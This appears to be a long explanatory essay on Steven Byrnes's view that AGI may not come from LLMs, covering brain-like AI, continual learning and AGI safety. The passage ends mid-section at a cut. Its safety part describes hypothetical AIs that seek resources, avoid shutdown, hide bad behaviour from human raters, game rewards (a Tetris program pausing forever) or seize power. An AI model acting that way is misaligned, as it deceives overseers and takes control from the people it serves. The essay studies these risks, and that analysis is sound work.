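# Steven Byrnes's case for preparing for AGI that is not a language model

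## What the 2023 post argues, and what it leaves open

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that would learn roughly as the human brain does. He doubts that today's chatbots will ever develop into AI that transforms the world, but he also thinks that very dangerous AI is coming. Many people find this combination odd, since skeptics of current AI usually tell people not to worry. In April 2023 Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, a short question-and-answer essay explaining why the two beliefs are consistent.

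A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train it to continue human text, then train it further and surround it with tools and other software, and Byrnes counts all of that as part of the LLM. LLMs are one *paradigm*, meaning a broad family of AI algorithms and training methods. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. LLM developers use some RL, but Byrnes thinks it is far more central to the brain. In 2023, his threshold was *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would radically change the world. In later writing he more often speaks of *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work things out and carry through large projects without human help, as people and societies do.

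### Six categories, and who counts as a plateau-ist

Byrnes takes it as obvious that transformative AI will come eventually, and asks what sort of algorithm it will be. He sorts the possibilities into six categories, (A) to (F), in a diagram. Categories (A) and (B) are LLMs. (C) is broad and includes many designs nobody has thought of. Deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, is central to (D). (E) covers neural networks that are not "deep" in the engineers' sense, including the human brain. Byrnes gives (F) negligible weight and does not discuss it further.

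Byrnes defines an "LLM-plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that (A) and (B), and usually (C), will stop improving before they become transformative. In a footnote, he allows a weaker version, in which LLMs keep improving but so slowly that another kind of AI becomes transformative first. People come to this view in two main ways. Some have a theory of what transformative AI must be able to do, and think LLMs are the wrong kind of system for it. Others are unimpressed by current LLMs, and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models improve enough.

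Byrnes is one of the theorists. He puts "pretty low weight" on (A), (B) and (C), though he is nervous about ruling out (C) because so much of it is unexplored. He considers (E) the most likely, and suspects he may be the only full-time researcher on existential risk from AI who treats it as a possibility. He gives no numerical probabilities. He also thinks the difference between (D) and (E) matters little for safety. His own research is about AI that combines RL with a learned model of the world, which could fall under (C), (D) or (E).

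Byrnes doesn't argue for any of this. He writes that whether LLMs will fall short is outside the post's scope, and that he finds it hard to discuss in public because of worries about "infohazards", information that does harm by spreading. He has ideas about what powerful AI requires and what LLMs lack, but he sees no benefit in sharing them if they are wrong, and if they are right, publishing them might help somebody build transformative AI sooner than he would like. This reasoning is coherent, but it leaves readers with a forecast they can't check. When a commenter asked how well the view had predicted GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, Byrnes replied that his forecasting record was basically nonexistent and that he wasn't trying to convert anyone.

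### Why a limit on LLMs would leave the danger in place

What he does argue for is a conditional: *if* LLMs fall short, the case for worrying about AI survives. In steps:

1. Transformative AI will come eventually, whether or not it is an LLM.
2. The reasons for thinking transformative AI dangerous don't depend on its being an LLM.
3. So if LLMs fall short, one route to the danger closes and the others stay open.

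Byrnes supports the first step with an existence proof. He argues that computer chips will someday be able to run algorithms like the brain's, as insightful as any human's but a hundred times faster, and that there could be trillions of copies operating trillions of robot bodies. His argument depends mostly on the premises that this is possible and that people will keep trying to achieve it.

For the second step, Byrnes points out that people were making the case for existential risk from AI long before LLMs existed, and that most of what they wrote never mentions LLMs. This shows that the worry did not start with LLMs, but it doesn't show that the worry is sound. Byrnes refers readers to other writing for that. So the argument won't persuade someone who never found the older case convincing. It is aimed only at people who think "LLMs can't do it" settles the matter by itself.

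One of Byrnes's two examples is Venkatesh Rao's essay "Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism", which runs to about 7,000 words and ends with the claim that a language model trained on internet data won't be a powerful agent, but an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes doubts that a literal body is necessary, but grants it for the sake of argument. He replies that people will obviously build AIs with robot bodies sooner or later, so the question is whether those AIs will be dangerous. As Byrnes reads the essay, Rao stops before addressing that question.

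In "Why I am not an AI doomer", Sarah Constantin agrees that AGI is possible in principle, that by default it kills everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denies only that this will happen soon and through bigger LLMs. Byrnes thinks she should have picked a different title, which seems a little hard on her. Someone who believes in a danger but thinks it is remote can reasonably refuse the label "doomer". Whether she is right to be calm is a separate question that depends on how remote the danger is.

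One commenter questioned the second step, asking whether AI unlike anything familiar might turn out easier to control. Byrnes had written that he would be slightly *less* worried if he thought (A)-type systems were enough for transformative AI. He answered that he was comparing LLMs with brain-like AI, or more broadly with AI in which RL is much more central, rather than with some unknown algorithm. He thinks that more RL generally makes AI less safe. The reply is fair, but it relies on a further belief about what will come instead of LLMs. Readers who don't share that belief can still accept the three steps above, but they have no particular reason to be more worried than an LLM enthusiast, as Byrnes is.

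### How much time a plateau would buy

Byrnes's answer to Constantin's question gives plateau-ists very little reassurance. In April 2023, he felt "pretty good" that transformative AI wouldn't arrive that year and thought it probably wouldn't in 2024 either, but he was less sure about each later year. His reasoning seems to be that if LLMs can't produce transformative AI, somebody must first develop another technique and scale it up, which takes more than a few months. But it needn't take more than ten or twenty years. AI in 2023 was very different from AI ten or twenty years earlier, and in another such period researchers could invent, refine and scale up a technique that didn't exist in 2023.

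Scott Alexander makes much the same point in his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks that even if people are right to tell him that LLMs can never be AGI and that AGI would take a new paradigm, they are wrong to conclude that it is too far off to worry about. He asks how much of a new paradigm AI would need. His list of landmark discoveries puts modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind LLMs) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as one of those, a wait of a few years would not be unusual. If it is as big as the neural network itself, which the list dates to the 1950s, the wait could be much longer.

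A commenter on Byrnes's post asked why anyone should expect a decisive algorithm to still be missing when so many people are already looking for better ones. Byrnes replied that insights don't appear as soon as people look for them. Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes could see no good reason why nobody had done it in 1962. The commenter suggested that hardly anyone would work on such a method without computers, but Byrnes was not persuaded, since 1960s computers could have run it. The example supports his claim that nobody can forecast when the next insight will come. It is not evidence that the next one will come quickly, because that one could also be twenty years late.

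### What safety researchers say they believe

Byrnes also criticized people who, like him, work on existential risk from AI. When asked directly, many of them said they put a lot of probability, even 50% or more, on transformative AI coming from outside (C). But everything they said and did looked to him as if they put all their probability inside (A) to (C), and often all of it in (A). Few of them would declare that "scale is all you need", but he thought many more quietly assumed it in their guesses about when transformative AI would arrive, how much computing power it would take, or what would make it safe or unsafe.

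Byrnes offers two explanations for why researchers concentrate on danger from LLM-like systems while admitting that it may never come. The charitable one is that this danger is more urgent and easier to work on, so the focus is sensible. The uncharitable one is that researchers don't really believe what they say they believe, in which case "maybe they should sort that out".

Byrnes admits that his evidence is thin. He hadn't done a survey, and was relying on what people wrote and on occasional conversations at conferences. An exchange under one of his later posts, *Four visions of transformative AI success*, shows how easily such impressions can mislead. Byrnes had placed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in a camp that mostly pictures transformative AI as a better LLM. A reader objected that Christiano probably puts less than 50% on that, if it means that most of the AI's abilities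 come from its initial training to imitate data. This could be another instance of the gap Byrnes describes, but it could equally be that Byrnes guessed Christiano's beliefs from his choice of research topic and got them wrong.

Byrnes does not say how researchers should divide their effort, but he grants that anyone unsure whether LLMs will plateau can reasonably put substantial effort into planning for the case where they don't. In the comments he gives his own reason for such planning, which is that LLMs might be powerful enough to carry out a successful coup against humanity even if they are far from the best possible AI. He had only recently begun to consider this possibility. He thought LLMs would not be that powerful, but he was not confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for it. He argued explicitly for spreading research across paradigms in his later writing.

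### Whether a pause would backfire

In the spring of 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was campaigning for a pause on "giant AI experiments". Byrnes concluded from his categories that a pause on training unprecedentedly large models would probably be good if transformative AI will be of type (A) or (B), maybe good if it will be of type (C), and probably counterproductive otherwise, which is awkward for someone who wants AI to slow down.

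Byrnes reasons that if LLMs won't lead to AGI, then the missing piece is an algorithm, and scale matters little. He thinks GPT-4's scale would be enough with better algorithms, and possibly far more than enough. He compares it to the brain, which he estimates does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip and almost certainly has less memory than a thousand of them. He also guesses that scaling and algorithmic research currently trade off against each other, so stopping scaling would speed up the search for algorithms.

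One commenter thought this got the effect of LLMs backwards. Even if LLMs never become transformative themselves, they help people write code, communicate and do research faster, and so bring the missing algorithm closer. A pause would then be neutral or better. Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and listed others on both sides:

- *A pause might slow algorithmic progress.* LLM research assistants would be worse. Perhaps researchers can only find better algorithms by doing many training runs of GPT-4's size or larger. And AI companies would have less profit to reinvest in research.
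- *A pause might speed it up.* Huge training runs may be a distraction from finding better algorithms. And with size capped, reaching the cutting edge would cost less, so more companies and researchers would be there, competing on algorithms alone.
- *Politics cuts both ways.* A pause now would be practice for a later one. But if nothing alarming followed, people might remember it as an overreaction.

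Byrnes said he might be wrong about LLMs, which would be a reason to pause. On balance he expected a pause to speed up progress on algorithms, though without "great confidence".

The commenter still leaned the other way, doubting that a pause would add much to the effort already going into algorithms and worrying that better tools would compound. Nobody in the exchange had data. Byrnes thought LLM assistants were useful, but not wildly more so than programming libraries or question-and-answer sites for coders. He was judging the models of early 2023, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the commenter's point deserves more weight now. The argument also has a gap. Byrnes says whether a pause would help or hurt if LLMs win and if something else does, but not by how much, and anyone who gives real weight to both possibilities needs to know the size of each effect.

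Byrnes proposed slowing algorithmic progress by asking AI researchers to stop publishing ideas relevant to transformative AI, and asking their managers to stop basing pay, hiring and promotion on open publication. He didn't expect this to cause much delay, and said he had no better ideas.

### Taking back the word "plateau"

In June 2026 Byrnes added a note at the head of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau", which he now thinks was "born of sloppy thinking". He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of levelling off. Stockfish 18, from 2026, crushes Stockfish 17, from 2024, which crushes the version from 2023. Yet nobody expects a chess engine to take over the world, because steady improvement at chess never turns into ability at anything else. He wrote that he should have said LLMs may or may not keep getting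 better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep LLMs from ever becoming transformative. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would get stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

This changes what the view predicts. If someone expects LLM progress to plateau, every year of rapid progress is evidence against them. The revised view is compatible with even a decade of rapid progress, as long as it happens in the areas the view allows for. Since Byrnes made the change after three years of rapid LLM progress, a suspicious reader may feel that he revised the prediction to avoid being wrong.

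The suspicion is partly unfair. The 2023 definition was already about falling short of *transformative* AI, and an LLM that transformed the world would refute either version. The revised claim is also stronger in one respect, because "always bad" at something allows no exceptions. One commenter in 2023 pointed out that doubts about LLMs can mean different things. A doubter may think only that the current design will fail however big it gets, or may think that every transformer-based language model will fail, while one with another architecture or training process will succeed. But Byrnes counts later training, tools and surrounding software as part of the LLM, so he can't easily attribute a surprising success to something else.

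Byrnes allows that an LLM transforming the world would refute his forecast, but by then the forecast would be of no use to anyone deciding what to prepare for. An earlier test would need a list, written in advance, of things LLMs will always be bad at, and the post doesn't include one.

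## Why Byrnes expects a different kind of AI

Byrnes has never published a full case against LLMs, and in 2026 he wrote that he doesn't plan to. But he has defended parts of it in posts and comment threads. In these, he describes the AI he expects instead, gives some reasons for doubting LLMs, and names some of the things he thinks LLMs will always be bad at.

### How a brain-like AI would work

Byrnes expects *brain-like AGI*. It would use learning algorithms similar to the human brain's, either because someone reverse-engineers the brain or because AI researchers arrive at the same ideas on their own.

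He divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he thinks it makes up more than 90% of the brain. It learns "from scratch", which means that at first its output is useless, like that of a neural network with random weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes). The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds what the genome fixes in advance, including reflexes such as vomiting and rules such as "pain is bad". The two work together roughly like this:

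1. *The Learning Subsystem builds a model of the world by predicting.* If you drop a ball and it bounces unexpectedly, next time you expect the bounce.
2. *The Steering Subsystem supplies rewards.* If you touch a hot stove, you get a negative reward and become less likely to do it again.
3. *Planning joins the two.* Your model predicts that jumping in the lake will make you wet and that being wet will make you cold. You dislike being cold, so you stay out, without having to jump in and see.

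The third step makes this *model-based* reinforcement learning, because the system uses a learned model of the world to plan for reward. Byrnes uses the term loosely. He guesses that researchers have published about 500 algorithms of this kind, and he thinks the brain's algorithm differs from all of them.

One puzzle is how a fixed set of instincts can reward things that aren't built into it. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, who has his own theory of how the brain trains itself, gives the example of a scientist who feels shame after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The hypothalamus has no concept of "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Once a circuit learns which thoughts tend to come before a reaction, those thoughts can trigger the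 reaction themselves. For example, a baby laughs when tickled because it detects a little danger while basically safe, and years later the same instinct responds to a joke.

Marblestone likes the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". In its favor, he cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution put many specific instincts in those regions and left the rest of the brain fairly generic. According to Byrnes, a few neuroscientists agree that most of the brain learns from scratch, a few disagree, and the vast majority have never considered it.

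### The argument from the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered and which LLMs lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm. For readers who doubt that, he offers the whole brain as evidence instead. Its design has to fit in our rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah.

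So a fairly compact algorithm can do all of that, though Byrnes adds that nobody knows what it is. There are dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortical layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. If one of those theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that reasons, runs companies and does everything else the cortex does.

The first half of this argument is strong, but the second has a gap, because AI engineers could have found much of the cortex's method without knowing it. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to Byrnes, thinks they have. He divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says modern AI has "substantially mastered" the first two. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) quotes Chandra Sripada's similar suggestion that LLMs and humans may converge on some of the same principles.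 If that is right, the missing piece might be a better set of rewards for networks much like today's, and the new paradigm would differ less from current AI than Byrnes expects.

Byrnes would presumably point to what current systems still can't do. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Marblestone agrees that no current AI learns fully continuously, although many researchers think a sufficiently large LLM wouldn't need to. In a talk, Byrnes also suggested that brains may use the one best algorithm for getting things done in the world, much as anyone who needs a Fourier transform of a big data set ends up using the same fast method. He said this wasn't a strong argument. Even if brains do have the best algorithm, a worse one might be good enough to transform the world. The cortex shows that there is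 another route to AGI, but Byrnes still needs an argument about LLMs to show that they can't get there.

### Where LLM abilities come from

Developers train LLMs in two main ways. In *imitative learning*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that mostly comes from humans. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever it did when it succeeded. Byrnes thinks RLVR matters, but that imitative learning matters far more.

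Byrnes's theoretical argument is that RLVR gives a model far less information than imitative learning does. In imitative learning, the model gets a correction on every token, so 10,000 tokens of text give 10,000 corrections. In RLVR, a 10,000-token attempt at a problem may receive only a single grade of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Byrnes estimates that even if RLVR took half the computing power used in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

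It is less clear how much that tells us about *abilities*. One reader asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their computing power on something so inefficient. Byrnes changed his claim from one about RL's contribution to capabilities to one about information content. Another reader pointed out that an LLM learns facts from its training data, such as which pastry a particular bakery is famous for, while RL may adjust its goals and general reasoning. Those adjustments could take very few bits and matter far more than such facts. Byrnes basically agreed, though he thought imitation shapes goals too.

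He also cites some experimental evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model trained with RLVR could solve a problem, the same model without RLVR could generally solve it too, given up to a thousand or so tries. This suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable. Byrnes warns against relying on this result because it is old by the standards of the field and comes from open models well behind the frontier.

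Liu and colleagues (2025) present evidence for the other side in the ProRL paper. They trained a small model with RL for longer than usual, and found tasks that it solved every time and that the original model never solved, however often it tried. They concluded that RL can discover "genuinely new solution pathways".

Byrnes is open to this but doesn't think ProRL proved it. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the probability of success becomes 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The model seems to go from complete failure to frequent success, even though the original model already got each step right some of the time. The graphs in the ProRL paper stop at 256 attempts, but on a problem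 like this one, even 256 million attempts wouldn't show whether RL had taught the model anything new.

Byrnes is right that the experiment can't settle the question, but his example also shows how much a model can do without any new steps. Most new proofs and software consist largely of familiar steps in an order nobody has tried. If RLVR can take a model from 10⁻²⁰ to 36% on such work, "mostly imitation" is a much weaker limit than it sounds.

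Byrnes makes a similar comparison in "bits of selection", where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success. In a made-up case, imitative learning raises the chance of doing some task from about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RL raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Imitation therefore contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10. But Byrnes says the difference between working 0.1% of the time and 90% of the time is a big deal. RL's 10 bits may matter most to anyone worried about what an AI can do.

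Byrnes concludes that LLMs should be best where they have both human examples to copy and answers that a computer can check, as in debugging software. He thinks it is still unclear whether checkable answers are enough without human examples in fields far from anything humans have thought about. In principle, RL can succeed without human examples. The game-playing system AlphaZero started with no human games and, in 72 hours of training, surpassed what people had learned about chess and go over centuries. Byrnes says that RLVR does nothing on that scale for LLMs today.

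One reader objected that Byrnes was criticizing the wrong system. The reader wrote that nobody expects LLMs "in their original form" to become AGI, and that the real candidate is an LLM trained in a huge variety of RL environments, with RL's share of the computing power growing from perhaps 20% to 80% or 95%. Byrnes answered that by 2026 the word "LLM" included RLVR, so he was already talking about that system, and he expects it to fall short as well. His answer clarifies his prediction but doesn't strengthen his argument, because the evidence that LLMs run mostly on imitation comes from the current mix of training. If the mix changes that much, he will need a reason that doesn't depend on the current one.

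### Learning that doesn't stop

His best candidate is *continual learning*, lasting learning that goes on while a system is in use. Byrnes thinks people who work on LLMs treat this too narrowly, as a memory problem, and so propose longer context windows (the text a model can take in at once) or better notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he says he means the way AlphaZero changes over a million games, or the way a person changes over 20 years in a new career, which no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip.

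Byrnes asks readers to imagine an LLM-style model trained to imitate a different AI, a deep Q network, as that network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. The model's developers then freeze its weights. Byrnes asks whether the frozen model could go on improving as the deep Q network would.

Byrnes says the imitator can't reproduce the deep Q network's learning, except on an imaginary computer of unlimited power. The deep Q network improved by repeatedly changing its weights, with each change building on earlier ones. The imitator can't change its weights, so it would have to simulate that whole process in its temporary calculations. The only practical way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to run them, and then, Byrnes writes, "you're not doing imitation learning". He has since said that the same goes for RLVR, because no kind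 of training can teach a frozen network to simulate such learning.

He applies the idea to LLMs with a second thought experiment. Suppose developers removed everything about linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Every concept in the subject depends on others (eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication), and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through them before it produces each token. A human student would need weeks or months to learn the subject, but her brain would be changing the whole time.

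A reader objected that the LLM doesn't have to understand everything at once. It can write itself an explanation of matrices, read that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors, and so on, and RL could train it to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes replied that these notes are just more textbook text, which the model must read "with fresh eyes" for each new token. The reader became somewhat less confident but still thought the approach could work, and added that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as a whole new field.

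Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes's reply assumes that no explanation, however well fitted to the model, could make the subject clear enough in one pass, which is what the experiment would test. His argument also covers only frozen networks. He would call repeatedly retraining an LLM on its own work real continual learning, but he doesn't think that would work either, at least in a closed system of LLMs that has to come up with useful new concepts. When a reader pointed to a recent system as a sign that it might, he declined to argue ("Time will tell!"), but noted that the system had relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, whereas humans did mathematics for centuries without such a tool.

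### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes took up the objection that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, even though there had long been a million-dollar prize for doing so. He wasn't sure that billions of dollars would have helped, and he thought the proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight. Mathematics has since become an uncomfortable subject for LLM skeptics.

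In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that proof-checking programs accepted every step.

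Byrnes used the problem, which had been open for 167 years, to show that an important idea can stay hidden for a long time. He never said that LLMs couldn't solve it. But it is a worse example now, because a company with very capable AI solved the problem once it made a serious attempt, and the proof is extremely inelegant.

How much the result shows about LLMs depends partly on who did what. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he chose the direction himself, starting somewhere simpler and then moving to an area where he saw a chance of combining two ideas, and that an important idea near the end came from Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician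 steered the work for months. Marcus is a longtime LLM skeptic, but his argument fits Alpöge's account. It also fits a comparison in *Foom & Doom 1*, where Byrnes imagines humans who can do bits of a large project but need angels to step in repeatedly and keep it on track.

But Claude had much less steering in the August attempt, which produced the progress on a related problem. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which collects such cases, warns that human expertise can still come in through the choice of problem, the training and the checking.

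Byrnes seems not to have commented publicly on the proof as of early December 2026. His latest replies on AI mathematics came earlier, when he was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that an OpenAI model settled in May. He compared mathematicians who read an AI's proof with a teenager who goes from her first number theory class to the research frontier. The teenager spends years acquiring concepts, and her later notes would baffle her younger self. The mathematicians learn something too, but in his view it is more like learning a stranger's name, because the result fits into concepts they already have. He also wrote that LLMs had not been coming up with useful new conceptual frames, and that mathematicians seemed to agree.

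Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, complains that skeptics are moving the goalposts faster than ever. A colleague had told him that AI isn't creative because it has never posed a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. That complaint doesn't really fit Byrnes, who made new concepts his criterion before the proof appeared.

The proof does challenge another of his claims, that LLMs "crash and burn" when the context window is full of interconnected complexity unlike anything in their training data. A proof of 17 million lines, much of it new and many of its parts resting on others, looks like that sort of complexity. Byrnes could answer that Lean catches mistakes, so the model can use an earlier result without understanding the whole, and that the concepts may all be old ones. Nobody can yet say whether they are. Romero (2026)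 reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". If mathematicians find a new way of thinking in the proof that they can use elsewhere, and that way of thinking came from Claude, it will be strong evidence against Byrnes's claim about conceptual frames.

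### What would prove him wrong

When a reader asked in 2026 whether his view of the risks had changed, Byrnes gave his fullest statement of what he thinks LLMs will never do. He wrote that humans can do a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He didn't defend this opinion, and he admitted that it was hard to turn into predictions. He was confident that LLMs couldn't wipe out humanity, invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours and colonize the galaxy. He was less confident about whether they could wipe out humanity if it didn't matter whether they survived afterwards, but leaned towards no. He wanted far more people working on the dangers of LLMs, though he considered brain-like AGI scarier, more neglected and more likely to cause a catastrophe.

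The galaxy prediction is no use as a warning, for obvious reasons. His other writing rules out some things that people could observe sooner:

- An LLM that has never seen linear algebra learns it from textbooks in its context window and goes beyond them.
- LLMs sealed off from the world for the equivalent of 100 years produce whole new fields of science, as he thinks a sealed community of human geniuses would.
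- An LLM writes a business plan, founds a company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention.

Byrnes's view allows that LLMs can settle famous conjectures with known concepts, find bugs, and finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a full day. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those jobs without learning anything new. He hasn't classified some intermediate cases, such as a year-long research project that an LLM completes from a one-sentence request. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists one that might soon matter, a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" that AI helped to produce in November. If physicists find that it works and that its central ideas are new and the AI's own, it would be hard to classify as work with known concepts.

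The linear algebra result is the easiest of the three forbidden results to look for. A developer could run the experiment now by training a capable model on carefully filtered data.

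## How the safety problem would change

Byrnes agrees that today's chatbots mostly behave well, and he doesn't think they are only pretending. But he thinks they behave well because of how they learn, and that brain-like AGI would learn differently. So he thinks the good behavior of LLMs is very little evidence that the next kind of AI will behave well.

### Where good behavior comes from

An LLM outputs whatever it predicts would come next in human text, so if people usually answer a question politely, the model does too. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing in human brains works this way. People copy each other only when they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

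A brain-like AGI would also have to *want* to copy people, and Byrnes sees no reason why it would. If it watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns what Ahmed wants and that people who queue get ice cream in a few minutes. Knowing this doesn't make it want ice cream, or want Ahmed to have any. Its wants come from its *reward function*, the part of the program that computes the reward. If nothing in the reward function gives it a reason to care about people, then to the AGI they are just complicated objects that it can use or that get in its way.

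This sort of indifference is dangerous in a system with long-term goals, because money, computers and not getting switched off are useful for almost any goal. Developers could try to build an AGI with no preferences about the future, but Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that such a system wouldn't get much done, and that a less careful company would soon outcompete its developers.

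Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can do impressive things in only two practical ways. It can imitate people who do them, or it can search for actions that lead to some result. RL and planning work by search, and by default they use any means available. Byrnes thinks they would turn "it's good if the human is happy" into making happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". RL researchers have seen milder versions of this for years. One Tetris-playing program learned to pause the game forever so that it could never lose.

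Unlike the Tetris program, a brain-like AGI would understand what its makers wanted. Byrnes doesn't find this reassuring, since hunters also understand the animals they kill. Humans are a stronger objection to his view, because by his own account the human brain runs on RL and planning, yet most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into our reward function. He therefore claims that a brain-like AGI would be ruthless unless somebody works out how to prevent it, so a lot depends on whether the obvious ways of preventing it would work.

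The most obvious way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which LLM developers already use. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions become the reward. Byrnes gives two reasons why this wouldn't work for a brain-like AGI.

One difference is that RLHF only nudges an LLM towards some of the behavior it has already learned from text, and developers often add a penalty to stop it drifting too far from that behavior. A brain-like AGI would start with no useful behavior, so all of its behavior would have to come from the reward, and the system would exploit any flaw in the ratings much more aggressively. When an LLM over-optimizes for ratings, it ends up printing "bean bean bean" or something equally harmless. Byrnes expects that a system good at planning would instead find a competent plan for getting high ratings.

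The other reason is that people can rate only what they see, so their ratings reward a system as much for hiding bad behavior as for avoiding it. Byrnes therefore thinks a good reward function must depend on what the system is thinking as well as what it does, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

Byrnes doesn't think LLMs would escape the problem if they did reach superintelligence. He argues that to get far beyond human knowledge, they would have to rely much more on RL and much less on imitation, and would lose what makes them nice. One reader suggested that an LLM might keep human-like goals as its training shifted towards RL, because it had started from human text. Byrnes replied that if such a system kept learning for centuries, its original training would matter less and less. He may be right, but neither of them can check. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast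 Doom Debates, Byrnes admitted that he had to make up how such an LLM would learn, since he doesn't believe one is possible.

### Two plans, and what is wrong with them

Byrnes imagines future programmers with a slot in their code labeled "reward function" and no idea what to put in it. At first they will try obvious things, and if the AI misbehaves they will switch it off, fix the problem and try again. That works until the AI is so capable that one failure would be a catastrophe. He is trying to write a good answer that he hopes they can look up by then. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, describes two plans.

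One approach is to shape the AGI's desires directly, so that it wants something the developers have chosen, such as obeying people, following the law or inventing a better solar cell. But a brain-like AGI never stops learning. It will think of options nobody had in mind when the developers gave it the desire, and its concepts will change. A desire to follow the law might mean something quite different after the AGI has spent a year rethinking what a law is. Byrnes is also uneasy about giving an AGI a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

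Developers could copy human social instincts by working out how the brain produces compassion and the wish to follow norms, then building something similar into the reward function. Byrnes guesses that the genome's version of these drives is equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees that some of the most relevant ideas for aligning AI will come from studying how the brain steers its own learning, but he is not a neutral judge, since Byrnes thanks him as a collaborator.

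Byrnes was still working on the instincts plan in July 2026. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are in trouble whatever we do. His biggest worry about the "sufficiently human-like" condition is that our instincts may only work well in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power. He expects superintelligence to be more like a million very fast, cooperating geniuses. If he is right, the AGI would be in the circumstances where he trusts those instincts least.

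Byrnes thinks both plans feel like "a hacky mess". He has come to see them as two points on a spectrum, but this hasn't helped much ("I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks"), and he has no better ideas. He is still less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence will kill everyone. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which had to produce our drives before those drives could shape our behavior. Byrnes thinks AGI programmers will write the drives themselves, which removes one step at which things can go wrong.

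### Which LLM safety work might transfer

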